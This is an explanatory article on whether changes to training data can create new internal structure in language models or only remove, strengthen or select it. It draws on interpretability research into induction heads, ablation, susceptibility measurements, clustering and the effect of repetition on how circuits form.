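# Can training data create new structure inside a language model, or only remove it?

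## What the question asks: removing, strengthening and creating structure

A language model is a neural network that estimates which piece of text comes next. The pieces are tokens: a token may be a word, part of a word, a space or a symbol such as a bracket. The tokens before the one at issue form its context, and for any context the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training compares these probabilities with real text. Whenever a token $y$ follows a context $x$ in the training text, the model incurs a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to $y$; a probability of 1/2 costs about 0.7, a probability of 1/100 about 4.6. Over $n$ such pairs the average loss is

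$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$$

Here $w$ stands for the model's weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. They start at random values set by the run's seed. After each batch of text, an optimisation procedure shifts them slightly in a direction that lowers the loss.

This procedure does not specify the internal structure of the finished model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on reverse-engineering neural networks, says that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Researchers can still find and measure structure inside trained models, and much of it depends on patterns in the training text, so changing the text should change the structure. It is less clear whether adding text can give a model a structure it would otherwise lack, or can only enlarge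 a structure the model would have developed anyway or make it appear earlier.

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in the context. The numbers initially encode the token at that position, and each layer adds to these numbers. Attention heads carry information between positions. A head assigns a weight to each position so far and adds a weighted mixture of what those positions hold to the current one. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token's position a large weight. The other main components, MLPs, transform the numbers at each position separately. Some small research models omit MLPs to make the rest easier to analyse.

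A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one identifiable computation. "Structure" is a broader term for any stable, measurable organisation inside a trained model. It includes circuits, features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept) and looser arrangements, such as a model's responses to whitespace tokens being ordered by how much whitespace came before.

### One induction head, step by step

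The induction circuit is small enough to follow by hand. Barez and colleagues use the example sequence A B C A B, where a good guess for the next token is C because C came after B last time. Two attention heads in different layers can produce that guess.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Added by the previous-token head | – | "follows A" | "follows B" | "follows C" | "follows A" |

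In the earlier layer, the previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about the token there into the current position. Position 3 therefore holds both its own token, C, and the information that B came before it. In a later layer, the induction head at position 5 matches the current token, B, against the information the previous-token head added. The match is at position 3, so the induction head attends to that position and copies the token there into the prediction, which raises the probability of C.

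The order of the layers matters. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the last token and the one the head must retrieve share no information at the start, so one layer has to link them before another can use the link. Consistent with this, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports these heads in two-layer models without MLPs but not in one-layer ones. Ordinary attention heads take on this role during ordinary training, without anyone designing them to. In the models that Olsson and colleagues followed, they did so abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

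The circuit works for any A and B rather than relying on stored phrases. Olsson and colleagues therefore define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where memorised phrases do not help. On ordinary text, the same mechanism favours "sat on the mat" after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". This is a simple case of in-context learning, in which a model uses earlier text in its input to predict later text better, without any change to its weights. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes a second type of head, which copies whole words and works in parallel with the token-by-token kind.

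Researchers can test what such a head does by ablating it, or switching it off. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating all the induction heads in models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their predictions on artificial token sequences to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse after ablation but stayed above chance, and ablating the same number of other heads made little difference. Ablation shows what a part of a finished model contributes, but not which text caused that part to form. To find that out, researchers have to change the text and train the model again.

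### Four claims about data and structure

"Training data shape a model's structure" can mean several things, and some are much easier to establish than others.

Removing a structure can mean using data to prevent it from forming. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained small models but excluded from the loss the tokens that most strongly formed induction patterns (token pairs that repeat within a context). Induction heads almost entirely failed to form.

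It can also mean that data change how strong a structure becomes, or when it appears. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated which training samples had the most influence on induction heads in Pythia, a public family of language models. They then retrained models of 14 to 160 million parameters with those samples, at most a tenth of the total, either deleted or duplicated. Deleting the samples suppressed or delayed the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same to random samples had very little effect. But all the models ended up with comparable scores on the usual test for induction heads, so the influential samples mostly affected how soon the heads formed.

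When several structures would fit the training data equally well, the data may determine which one forms. Wang and Murfet trained models to classify strings of parentheses, chosen so that checking for proper nesting and just counting the parentheses both always gave the right answer. Adding particular kinds of examples changed how many models learned each method. But both methods had already appeared among models trained on the original data, so the added examples selected between existing methods rather than creating a new one.

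The strongest claim is that changing the data can create a structure that matched models lack. Matched models have the same architecture, training procedure and length of training, and differ only in the data. Each condition needs several seeds to rule out luck. Olsson and colleagues demonstrated this kind of effect for a change in architecture. They altered the attention computation so that each position had access to information about the previous token without a separate head to fetch it. One-layer models with this "smeared key" acquired in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models never develop, even late or weakly, which makes the comparison clean. A claim that data created a structure needs the same sort of contrast, with the architecture held fixed.

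The word "induce" can be ambiguous here. In ordinary scientific English, inducing a structure means bringing it about, but induction heads are named after inductive reasoning, such as inferring that B will probably follow A because it did before. Wang and Murfet use both senses, and they label two sets of models Induce-2x and Induce-4x because induction patterns count two or four times as much towards the loss. Those models form the induction circuit sooner and more strongly than the baseline models, which also form it. This is strengthening in the terms above, so "create" is a safer verb than "induce" for the claim that data produces new structure.

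### Why removal says little about creation

Wang and Murfet wrote in an appendix in January 2026 that "destroying structure is easier than creating it." They tried both on an attention-only transformer with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight heads each. Collapsing runs of spaces in the training text broke up an ordered arrangement of whitespace tokens inside the model. After they added long runs of closing braces, a similar arrangement appeared for brackets. They regard the bracket result as the stronger validation of their approach, and as evidence that amplifying a pattern can do more than strengthen existing structure.

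Removal and creation experiments differ partly for a logical reason. Suppose a model trained on ordinary text develops structure S, and the same model trained on text without pattern P does not. Then P was needed, given that architecture and the rest of that text. It does not follow that adding P to text that lacked it would produce S. S might also depend on another pattern that the ordinary text happened to contain. The architecture might be incapable of S, as a plain one-layer model is incapable of the two-layer induction circuit however repetitive its training text. Or the model might lower its loss on P in some other way, such as by memorising the most common sequences. All of these possibilities are open in a creation experiment, whereas a removal experiment rules them out from the start because its baseline model contains S.

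Removal is also a fairly safe prediction. Optimisation favours whatever lowers the loss, and tracking the length of a run of spaces doesn't lower the loss if the text contains no such runs. It would be more surprising if the structure formed anyway.

A deletion that fails to prevent a structure can be equally uninformative. Chen and colleagues found that induction scores still rose noticeably when they randomly excluded 95% of the training samples from learning. Repetition is common throughout natural text, so a deletion that misses some of it may only slow the development of induction heads. They present their deletions as a test of whether the influential samples are necessary and their duplications as a test of whether they are sufficient. But duplication was shown to be sufficient only to speed up the development of heads that the models also form on the unaltered text. The experiment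 did not test whether those samples could produce induction heads in a model that would otherwise have none.

### Ways to change the data

The experiments on all four claims draw on a small stock of operations:

- Delete text. Barez and colleagues describe work by O'Brien and colleagues (2026), who trained three models of 6.9 billion parameters on differently filtered text and were able to keep out knowledge that served as a proxy for biohazardous capabilities.
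- Rewrite it. Wang and Murfet replaced each run of consecutive spaces with a single space or, where one or more newlines followed the spaces, replaced the whole stretch with a single newline.
- Re-weight the loss. They also left the text alone and multiplied the loss on strong induction patterns by 0, 2 or 4.
- Insert text. For their bracket experiment they turned each closing brace, with 50% probability, into a run of random length between 1 and 50.
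- Reorder it. Bruijns and colleagues (2026), again as Barez and colleagues report, showed a model one task before another and found that it packed the two into separable circuits.

These are less distinct than they look. Re-weighting multiplies each term in the sum for $L(w)$ by a coefficient $c_i$:

$$L_c(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$$

Deleting a sample amounts to setting its coefficients to 0, and duplicating it is close to setting them to 2. (A token with weight 0 stays in the context, where it can still help to predict later tokens, whereas deleted text is gone.) All of these operations rescale patterns that the text already contains. Rewriting and inserting can add pairs of context and token that the text never had, so they are the more obvious ways to create a structure, although putting more weight on a pattern that was too rare to matter could in principle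 do the same. Reordering leaves the sum unchanged and has an effect only because each training step starts from the model's weights after the previous step. Many real interventions combine several of these operations. For example, "pre-pretraining", which *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) describes as training on a formal language before natural language, both inserts text and fixes its place in the order.

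It is also hard to change one pattern without changing others. Barez and colleagues cite experiments by Borkar and colleagues (2025) in which deleting some people's personal information could increase a model's memorisation of what remained, and adding one person's information multiplied the memorisation of other people's by about 7.5. A structure that appears after data is added may therefore result partly from side effects of the addition. Separating these from the intended effect takes further training runs with control data, and Barez and colleagues note that cost already keeps controlled changes to training data rare at realistic scales. Much of the direct evidence on whether data can create structure therefore comes from models small enough to train many times.

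## How internal structure is measured

Many of the measurements below come from one small transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads each, and no MLPs. It trained for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a public collection of text that ranges from legal opinions to computer code. Researchers label its heads by layer and position, counting from zero, so 1:6 is the seventh head in the second layer.

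Someone looking for an induction circuit in such a model would start with attention patterns, which take almost no computing to record, and then try ablation. Susceptibilities take far more computing, but they can reveal structure that nobody was looking for.

### Scores for single heads

To compute a prefix-matching score, take $m$ different random tokens and repeat the whole sequence once. At position $t$ in the second half, the current token has occurred once before, and the token that followed it then is at position $t-m+1$. The score is the head's average attention to that position:

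$$\text{prefix}(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{2m} a_h(t,\; t-m+1)$$

Here $a_h(t,s)$ is head $h$'s attention weight from position $t$ to position $s$. A perfect induction head scores 1, and on a long sequence a head that spreads its attention evenly scores close to 0. The previous-token score is the average attention from position $t$ to position $t-1$, and it can be computed on any text.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) lists 0:1 and 0:4 as the small model's previous-token heads and 1:6 and 1:7 as its induction heads. It also includes 0:5, which attends to the current token, in the induction circuit.

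These scores detect only patterns that someone has already thought of, and they show where a head attends rather than how it affects the prediction. For example, *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier reports of "anti-induction" heads, which suppress repeated patterns. An attention score alone can't distinguish these heads from ones that raise the probability of the repeated token. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues more generally that attention patterns are correlations. They can suggest hypotheses, but establishing a cause requires an intervention such as ablation.

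The choice of score also affects when a circuit seems to form. In the small model, the prefix-matching scores of the two induction heads changed mostly between about step 8,500 and step 17,500. K-composition, which measures how strongly the induction heads use the output of the previous-token heads, had been rising gradually since about step 2,000. These results are compatible because the two layers may begin to link up well before the attention pattern is clean. Whether a change of data appears to make the circuit form sooner may therefore depend on which score the researchers compare.

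### Switching heads off

The simplest way to ablate a head is to replace its output with zero. When earlier researchers ablated heads 1:0 to 1:5 in the small model, it mainly got worse at predicting n-grams (common token sequences) and skip n-grams (the same sequences with gaps). Baker and colleagues therefore call these six the multigram heads. Heads 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5 had also been found by ablation to help predict matching closing brackets.

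Setting a component's output to zero can disturb later layers even where the component was contributing nothing specific, because those layers have adapted to its usual output, which may be far from zero. Replacing the output with its average keeps the constant part and removes only the variation.

Zeroing a model's heads and replacing their output with an average can give very different results. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) tested the eight first-layer heads of a model together, using a task score called "closer contrast". On synthetic data the intact model scored 3.56. Zeroing the heads lowered the score by 1.78, which on its own would suggest that they account for half of the performance, but substituting their average output at each position lowered it by only 0.14, or 3.9%. The two methods agreed much more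 closely on natural text, where the drops were 2.28 and 1.69 from a score of 13.16, but that comparison rests on only 187 positions.

Ablation can also understate a component's importance. Baker and colleagues discuss "self-repair", in which later layers counteract the effect of an ablation in earlier ones. They also mention the suggestion that "repair" may be the wrong description, because an ablated model operates on internal inputs unlike any that occurred during training.

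Ablation, which means removing a component, is still the most direct way to test whether a behaviour depends on a particular structure. But the experimenter has to choose which component to remove and which behaviour to measure, which is hard when nobody has described the structure yet.

### Susceptibilities

The term "susceptibility" comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to a weak magnetic field. Baker and colleagues treat a slight change in the training data as the field and ask how one component of the model would respond.

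They first need something to observe. Let $w^*$ be the trained weights and $C$ a component such as one attention head. Hold every weight outside $C$ at its trained value, let the weights inside $C$ vary, and record how much the overall loss changes:

$$\phi_C(w) = L(w) - L(w^*) \qquad \text{(only the weights in } C \text{ differ from } w^*)$$

They then consider a whole cloud of weight settings around $w^*$, in which settings with a higher loss are less probable:

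$$p(w) \propto \exp\left\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right\}$$

$L_n$ is the loss on a sample of $n$ pieces of text. The number $n\beta$ sets how strongly the cloud is concentrated on weights with low loss, and $\gamma$ sets how close it stays to the trained weights. The average of $\phi_C$ over the cloud, $\langle\phi_C\rangle$, reflects how much the loss rises when $C$'s weights move. Multiplying this average by $n\beta$ gives an estimate of the component's local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly a solution constrains the weights.

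Now suppose that a small fraction $h$ of the training data comes from a new source. Let $\Delta L(w)$ be a setting's loss on the new source minus its loss on the old data. A setting with a high $\Delta L$ becomes less probable, by a factor of roughly $\exp\{-n\beta h\,\Delta L(w)\}$. If the settings that lose probability also have a high $\phi_C$, then $\langle\phi_C\rangle$ falls. Differentiating with respect to $h$ makes this exact:

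$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle\phi_C\rangle\Big|_{h=0} = -\operatorname{Cov}(\phi_C, \Delta L)$$

The covariance on the right involves only the original cloud. An experimenter can therefore use one set of samples to estimate the response to any number of data changes without retraining the model.

The smallest possible change puts slightly more weight on one token $y$ in one context $x$. If $\ell_{xy}(w) = -\log p(y \mid x, w)$ is the loss on that token, its per-token susceptibility is

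$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\operatorname{Cov}(\phi_C,\; \ell_{xy} - L)$$

The response to a whole data source should be the average of the responses to its tokens. Baker and colleagues compared such averages with separate estimates for entire datasets and found a correlation of 0.958. The line of best fit had a slope of 9.79, where their theory predicted 10. This supports the calculation, but it doesn't show that susceptibilities identify real structure.

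Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) draws samples from the cloud by running gradient descent with Gaussian noise added at every step. The noise moves the weights around while the loss gradient and the $\gamma$ term pull them back. The per-token values come from four chains of 100 draws for each head.

### A covariance worked by hand

This table shows the arithmetic with four draws and invented numbers. The loss at the trained weights is set to 3.0, and only one head's weights differ between the columns. The example uses one set of samples, whereas the published estimator takes one of its averages from a second set in which all the weights vary.

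| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ | $w_4$ | Mean | $\chi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall loss $L$ | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 | |
| $\phi_C = L - 3.0$ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | |
| Loss on a repeated token | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | −0.07 |
| Loss on a word ending | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.8 | +0.07 |
| Loss on a bracket | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | +0.035 |

For the repeated token, $\ell_{xy}-L$ takes the values −2.0, −1.8, −1.6 and −1.0. Its mean is −1.6, so its deviations from the mean are −0.4, −0.2, 0 and 0.6. The deviations of $\phi_C$ are −0.2, −0.1, 0 and 0.3. Multiplying them in pairs and averaging gives

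$$\operatorname{Cov} = \frac{0.08 + 0.02 + 0 + 0.18}{4} = 0.07, \qquad \chi = -0.07$$

The disturbances to this head that hurt the model overall hurt its prediction of the repeated token even more, as one would expect if the head helps to predict that token. Baker and colleagues say that a head with a negative susceptibility *expresses* the token. With the word ending, the disturbances that hurt the model overall make the token more probable. Baker and colleagues call this *suppression*, meaning that the intact head lowers the token's probability, perhaps by making a different continuation more probable.

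"Suppression" can be too strong a word, because a positive susceptibility can mean that the head suppresses a token or only that it helps with that token less than with most others. This head has no effect on the bracket, for example, yet the bracket's susceptibility is positive because its loss stays the same while the average loss rises. The researchers subtract each head's mean value before analysing the results, but that doesn't remove the problem, since the mean over the training distribution is already zero.

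### What the estimates leave out

A susceptibility describes the distribution of weights around the current ones. As *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out, it is an expectation, not a record of what the network does when training continues. The paper also objects that the framework doesn't test whether the response is reproducible, because it includes no independent continuations of training to compare. This is a serious gap for the question of whether data can create structure. A susceptibility can help researchers choose which data to add, but they have to retrain the model to see what those data do.

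It is also a first-order quantity, so it describes small changes. If a model has not begun to develop any structure for a pattern, its components should hardly respond to a little more of that pattern in the training data. A weak response is therefore poor evidence about what structure a large increase would eventually create.

Susceptibilities also don't agree with ablation token by token. Baker and colleagues compared the two measures for two attention heads on computer code and mathematics problems and found negligible correlation. They take this to mean that susceptibilities carry information that ablation misses. That may be true, but it also means that the evidence for susceptibilities has to come from something other than ablation.

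The sampling adds its own uncertainty. Successive SGLD draws are correlated, and the researchers say the effect of the sampler's settings on the estimates "remains poorly understood". Sampling also takes a lot of computing. The per-token estimates for four training runs of the 3-million-parameter model used 16 A100 graphics processors for about 50 hours each. Estimates for a single checkpoint cost around \$2,000 for the Pythia model with 410 million parameters and around \$5,000 for the one with 1.4 billion.

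### The response matrix

Each token in context has one susceptibility per head, which makes 16 numbers for the small model. Wang and colleagues sampled 20,000 tokens from each of 13 datasets and stacked their susceptibilities into a response matrix with 260,000 rows and 16 columns. They then rescaled each column so that every head had the same mean and spread. Wang and Murfet later inverted a response matrix to choose how to change the data.

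Principal component analysis finds the main directions in which the rows vary. The first component, PC1, is the direction of greatest variation, PC2 is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to PC1, and so on. Each head has a loading on each component, which measures how much the head contributes to that direction, and each token has a position along it.

PC1 accounted for 98.8% of the variance at step 900 and 95.2% at the end of training. All the heads load on it with the same sign, so a token's position along PC1 is roughly its average susceptibility. Word endings, repeated tokens and closing brackets tend towards the positive end, and word starts and spaces towards the negative end. Baker and colleagues suggest this pattern arises because the model has learned where words begin and end. Since all the heads share PC1, it isn't very useful for working out what any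 one of them does.

PC2 explains only 2.6% of the variance but is more informative. When Baker and colleagues analysed each layer separately, the heads with positive PC2 loadings were 0:1, 0:4 and 0:5 in the first layer and 1:6 and 1:7 in the second, exactly the heads that earlier work had assigned to the induction circuit. Repeated tokens lay towards the negative end of PC2, which means that the circuit's heads express them while the other heads suppress them, relative to one another. Word endings showed the opposite pattern. The result held in all four seeds, even though different heads formed the circuit in each.

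This is the best evidence that the method finds something real, but it is a validation rather than a discovery, because the researchers recognised the circuit from labels they already had. The match was much looser for PC3, which had some connection with brackets and whose five positively loaded heads included the three known bracket heads.

PC2 is also less clear when both layers go into one matrix, as in Wang and colleagues' analysis. The loadings were broadly positive in the first layer and negative in the second. The previous-token and current-token heads had the largest loadings, and the induction heads had the least negative ones in their layer. PC2 seems to track the balance between the induction circuit and the rest of the model, but it would be difficult to identify the circuit's heads from the joint matrix without already knowing them. The timing does fit, since PC2's share of the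 variance among repeated tokens rose from 2.3% at step 9,000 to 6.4% at step 17,500, while the prefix-matching scores were also rising.

A principal component's share of the variance is a poor guide to how interesting it is. In the second layer alone, PC1 explained 99.14% of the variance and PC2 only 0.39%, but PC2 separated the induction heads from the multigram heads.

### The UMAP picture

Each component from PC3 onwards in the joint matrix explains less than 1% of the variance, and there is no obvious cutoff. Wang and colleagues therefore used UMAP, which plots high-dimensional points in two or three dimensions while keeping near neighbours together as far as possible.

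Their picture of the trained model shows a long, thin body that they call the "rainbow serpent". Its length follows the first principal component and its thickness follows the second, with word endings along one side and repeated tokens along the other. The body thickened as the induction circuit formed. A region of whitespace tokens, called the spacing fin, projects from the body but is not visible in a plot of the first three principal components.

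No flat picture can reproduce distances in 16 dimensions, so some of what UMAP shows may be an artefact. Biologists use UMAP to display gene activity in single cells, a practice Chari and Pachter (2023) criticised in *The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics*. Wang and colleagues refer readers to that paper and acknowledge that UMAP does not preserve global structure and draws points at roughly uniform density even where the data are uneven. A badly chosen setting can also produce clusters that aren't in the data.

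They reply that they rely only on large-scale features that depend on which points are near each other, which UMAP is designed to preserve. They redrew the picture with the number of neighbours ranging from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed anything that did not appear every time. This is a reasonable defence of the clusters, but it doesn't cover the length of a projection, the width of a gap or the overall outline, and the researchers advise caution about the serpent's geometry. A claim based on one of those features needs to be checked against the original 16 numbers.

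### Clusters in Pythia-14M

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by searching for groups in the full space, and used UMAP only for illustration. They studied a larger model, Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters, and measured how 32 of its components responded to 780,000 tokens in context.

The researchers first removed the variation that all the components share. Then they linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours and looked for groups with low conductance, which is roughly the share of a group's links that lead out of it. Starting from a random token, the algorithm ranked nearby tokens by how often a random walk would visit them and cut the ranking where this would break the fewest links. It then set aside the tokens above the cut and started again elsewhere. This produced 510 clusters.

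Many of the clusters reflect what a token does in its context. Asterisks for multiplication and asterisks for italics fall into different clusters, as do opening brackets after a function name and those that introduce option (a) in a list. Different tokens can also share a cluster, as "will", "must", "should" and "would" do when they follow a subject. A language model wrote the cluster labels and the researchers reviewed them. They judged that, in most of 30 randomly sampled clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the examples.

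For an outside comparison they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large stock. If $a$ is the activity at one position, the autoencoder computes

$$z = \operatorname{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

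ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ so that $\hat a$ is close to $a$ while most entries of $z$ are zero. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, which researchers interpret by looking at the text that activates it. Here $a$ had 512 entries and $z$ had 32,768.

Gordon and colleagues counted a feature as a match for a cluster if it was unusually active on the cluster's tokens in at least 80% of the contexts they checked. "Unusually active" meant that the feature's activation ranked in roughly the top tenth of positions in a 60-token window. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match. Almost all the matching features were selective and were active on fewer than 5% of tokens from other clusters.

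The agreement is encouraging because autoencoders use a model's activity, while susceptibilities use the effect of disturbing its weights. But the figure has no obvious benchmark. The autoencoders came from a different model, Pythia-70M, since none were available for Pythia-14M. Each token belongs to at most one cluster but usually activates several features, so a cluster that matches no feature is not necessarily spurious. A match is weaker evidence when a cluster contains a single recurring token, because a feature that recognises the token would be enough to produce the match.

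They also tested whether the careful sampling was necessary by replacing it with plain Gaussian noise around the trained weights. PC1's share of the variance rose from 71% to 87%, the number of clusters fell from 510 to 288, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate clusters. So the shape of the loss around the trained weights does affect the results, but the test also suggests that part of the shared direction appears no matter how the weights are disturbed.

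The evidence from larger models is mixed. When Gordon and colleagues recomputed the links using five larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, the Pythia-14M clusters were still recognisable as groups, while random sets of tokens were not. But when they searched for clusters directly in those models, they found only 241 to 358. They suggest this is because sampling is harder in larger models, distances become noisier, or responses to more patterns blur the groups together.

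### Patterns in the data and responses in the model

Tokens might form a cluster because of the text or because of the model, and Gordon and colleagues offer a way to separate the two. They break the true next-token probabilities down into patterns, or modes, by a matrix factorisation. A token's susceptibility vector is then

$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar\chi$$

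The coefficient $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ measures how much a pair of modes accounts for $y$ following $x$, and it depends only on the text. The vector $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the model's response to that pair, and $\bar\chi$ is a constant. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar coefficients and should end up close together. If the model does not respond to a mode, tokens that differ only in that mode will not separate, however different they look to a reader.

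Nobody can compute the modes of real text in full, so this is an explanation of why clusters should form, not a measurement. It implies that two models trained on different text should be probed with the same tokens. Otherwise, a new cluster might reflect only the new text in the sample.

The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, matters for a similar reason. The small model's tokenizer has a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens and often makes each space a separate token, so an indented line of code can begin with a long run of identical tokens. Pythia's tokenizer has single tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces. Tracking whitespace is therefore a different task in the two models, and Wang and colleagues say their tokenizer probably influenced how prominent the spacing fin became.

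The definition of structure also limits what these measurements can show, because a coherent pattern of responses might come from one mechanism, from several, or from weights that also do other work. Wang and colleagues compare their approach to genomics, where biologists group genes that respond together before they know what the genes do. In the induction circuit, researchers can name the head that fetches the previous token and the head that copies the prediction, but they have no comparable account of the whitespace arrangement, which seems to be spread over many heads.

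Wang and colleagues propose using such patterns as targets for closer mechanistic study. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* did something similar with the eight first-layer heads. All eight ranked among the top 23 of 144 components by their response to disturbed weights, which made them a candidate group. The ablations then tested what the group contributed.

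## Which kinds of repetition build structure and which damage it

Text can repeat within one context or across the whole corpus, and the two kinds of repetition encourage a model to learn different computations. Adding repetitive text therefore does not necessarily produce more induction heads, even though these heads make use of repetition.

A training set might contain 100 stories about a woman called Marta, each of which gives her a different surname and uses it twice, so that "Marta Quill" appears twice in one story and "Marta Boone" twice in another. A model that relies only on its weights can do no better than give each surname a probability of 1/100 after "Marta", for a loss of about 4.6 nats each time. A model that copies the surname from earlier in the story can bring the second loss close to zero, and copying also works on a new story with a new surname.

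In the other version, the sentence "Marta Quill sold the boat" appears once in every story. The model can't copy "Marta Quill" from earlier in the context, but it can store the sentence in its weights, and then the loss on that sentence falls to almost nothing. Storing it doesn't help the model predict any other sentence.

Repeated words make copying useful only if the same word tends to follow them each time. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes an artificial language in which each token depends only on the one before it, with fixed probabilities. Its sequences often lack consistent repeated pairs, which prevents induction heads, the circuit that does this copying, from emerging. Two-layer transformers can learn the circuit if certain "trigger" tokens always have the same successor.

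In an early study of this trade-off, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to label an image after seeing a few labelled examples. According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025), the models learned more from context and stored less in their weights when the data were bursty, meaning that similar items arrived in clusters. Variation within classes and changing class membership had the same effect. Only a Zipfian distribution of labels, in which an item's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, produced both kinds of learning at once. Word frequencies in natural language are roughly Zipfian.

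### How often and how reliably pairs repeat

Aoyama and colleagues looked for equivalent conditions in a two-layer language model with 50 million parameters. They first trained it on web text while varying the share of chunks that contained a repeated bigram (a pair of adjacent tokens). More repetition gave stronger induction heads, and none formed when only 30% of chunks had a repeat. None formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer either, perhaps because these contain too few repeats.

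They then separated two properties of the repeats. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that bring back an earlier token A, which had some other token B after it. *Reliability* is the probability that B follows A again:

$$P_A = P(A,B,\ldots,A), \qquad P_B = P(B \mid A,B,\ldots,A)$$

Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens has 100 returns of this kind, and 30 of them are followed by the old successor. Its frequency is 0.1 and its reliability is 0.3. Another text of the same length with 300 returns, 30 of them followed by the old successor, has the same number of repeated pairs, but a frequency of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.1.

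The researchers trained 60 models on text sampled from the bigram statistics of web pages, each with a different combination of the two values. The first text in the example lies on the side of the grid where induction heads formed, and the second does not. At a reliability of 0.1 they never formed, even at a frequency of 0.9. This makes sense if a copied guess has to be right often enough to be worth making. The fitted boundary, where the best prefix-matching score in the model reaches one half, is

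$$P_B = 0.156 \times P_A^{-0.378}$$

The required reliability is about 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01, 0.37 at 0.1 and 0.16 at 0.9.

This is close to the comparison needed to show that training data can create structure, because the models differ only in their data. Models just below the boundary might still form induction heads if trained on more than the one billion tokens they received, and the text is only semi-natural. But the result shows more than repetition strengthening existing heads.

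Repetition was not sufficient. In a third experiment, Aoyama and colleagues built nine artificial languages that differed in whether a token affected the next one (local dependency), whether tokens fell into categories, and how skewed token frequencies were. Models trained on languages without local dependency formed no induction heads by the prefix-matching test, even when the frequency and reliability of repetition were both 0.9, although other measures showed some partial copying. Categories and skew mattered only near the boundary between repetition levels that produced induction heads and those that didn't. At a repetition frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, only the language with local dependency, categories and skew produced them. Real text has all these properties in varying amounts, and some of it is extremely repetitive, like the LaTeX and XML samples that Chen and colleagues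 found to speed up the formation of induction heads.

### Why repetition helps attention to form

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why repetition has this effect. Sparse attention is attention concentrated on a few tokens, and both layers of the induction circuit require it. In the paper's simplest task, the input is a sequence of $T$ random vectors with $d$ entries each, and the correct output is a fixed linear transformation of the last vector. The model must learn both to attend to the last vector and to apply the transformation.

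At first the model spreads its attention evenly. With 512 vectors, the relevant one gets about 0.2% of the attention, which leaves very little signal for learning the transformation. Until the model has learned some of the transformation, attending to the right vector barely helps. The loss therefore stays on a plateau until progress on attention and progress on the transformation start to reinforce each other, then drops suddenly. Without repetition, the length of the plateau grows roughly as $T\sqrt d$.

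Both kinds of repetition shorten it. If the relevant vector appears $B$ times in the context, or if the same special vector takes the relevant position in a fraction $p$ of all training samples, the plateau lengths scale as

$$\frac{T\sqrt d}{B} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{T\sqrt d}{\sqrt{p^2d+(1-p)^2}}$$

Putting four copies of the relevant content in the context cuts the plateau to a quarter, because that content starts with four times as much attention. With $d = 64$, using the special vector half the time has about the same effect. The model quickly learns what to do with that vector, which shifts attention towards the right position for all the others.

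Zucchet and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task that an induction head can solve. The model sees a list of key–value pairs and then one of the keys, and has to output the matching value. Repeating the relevant key within the context made the ability emerge up to four times sooner, and repeating certain keys across samples made it emerge up to twice as soon, even when the test data had no repetition. Too much repetition led to shortcuts. For example, when the key appeared several times, the model could choose the most frequent value, which fails on a list without repeats.

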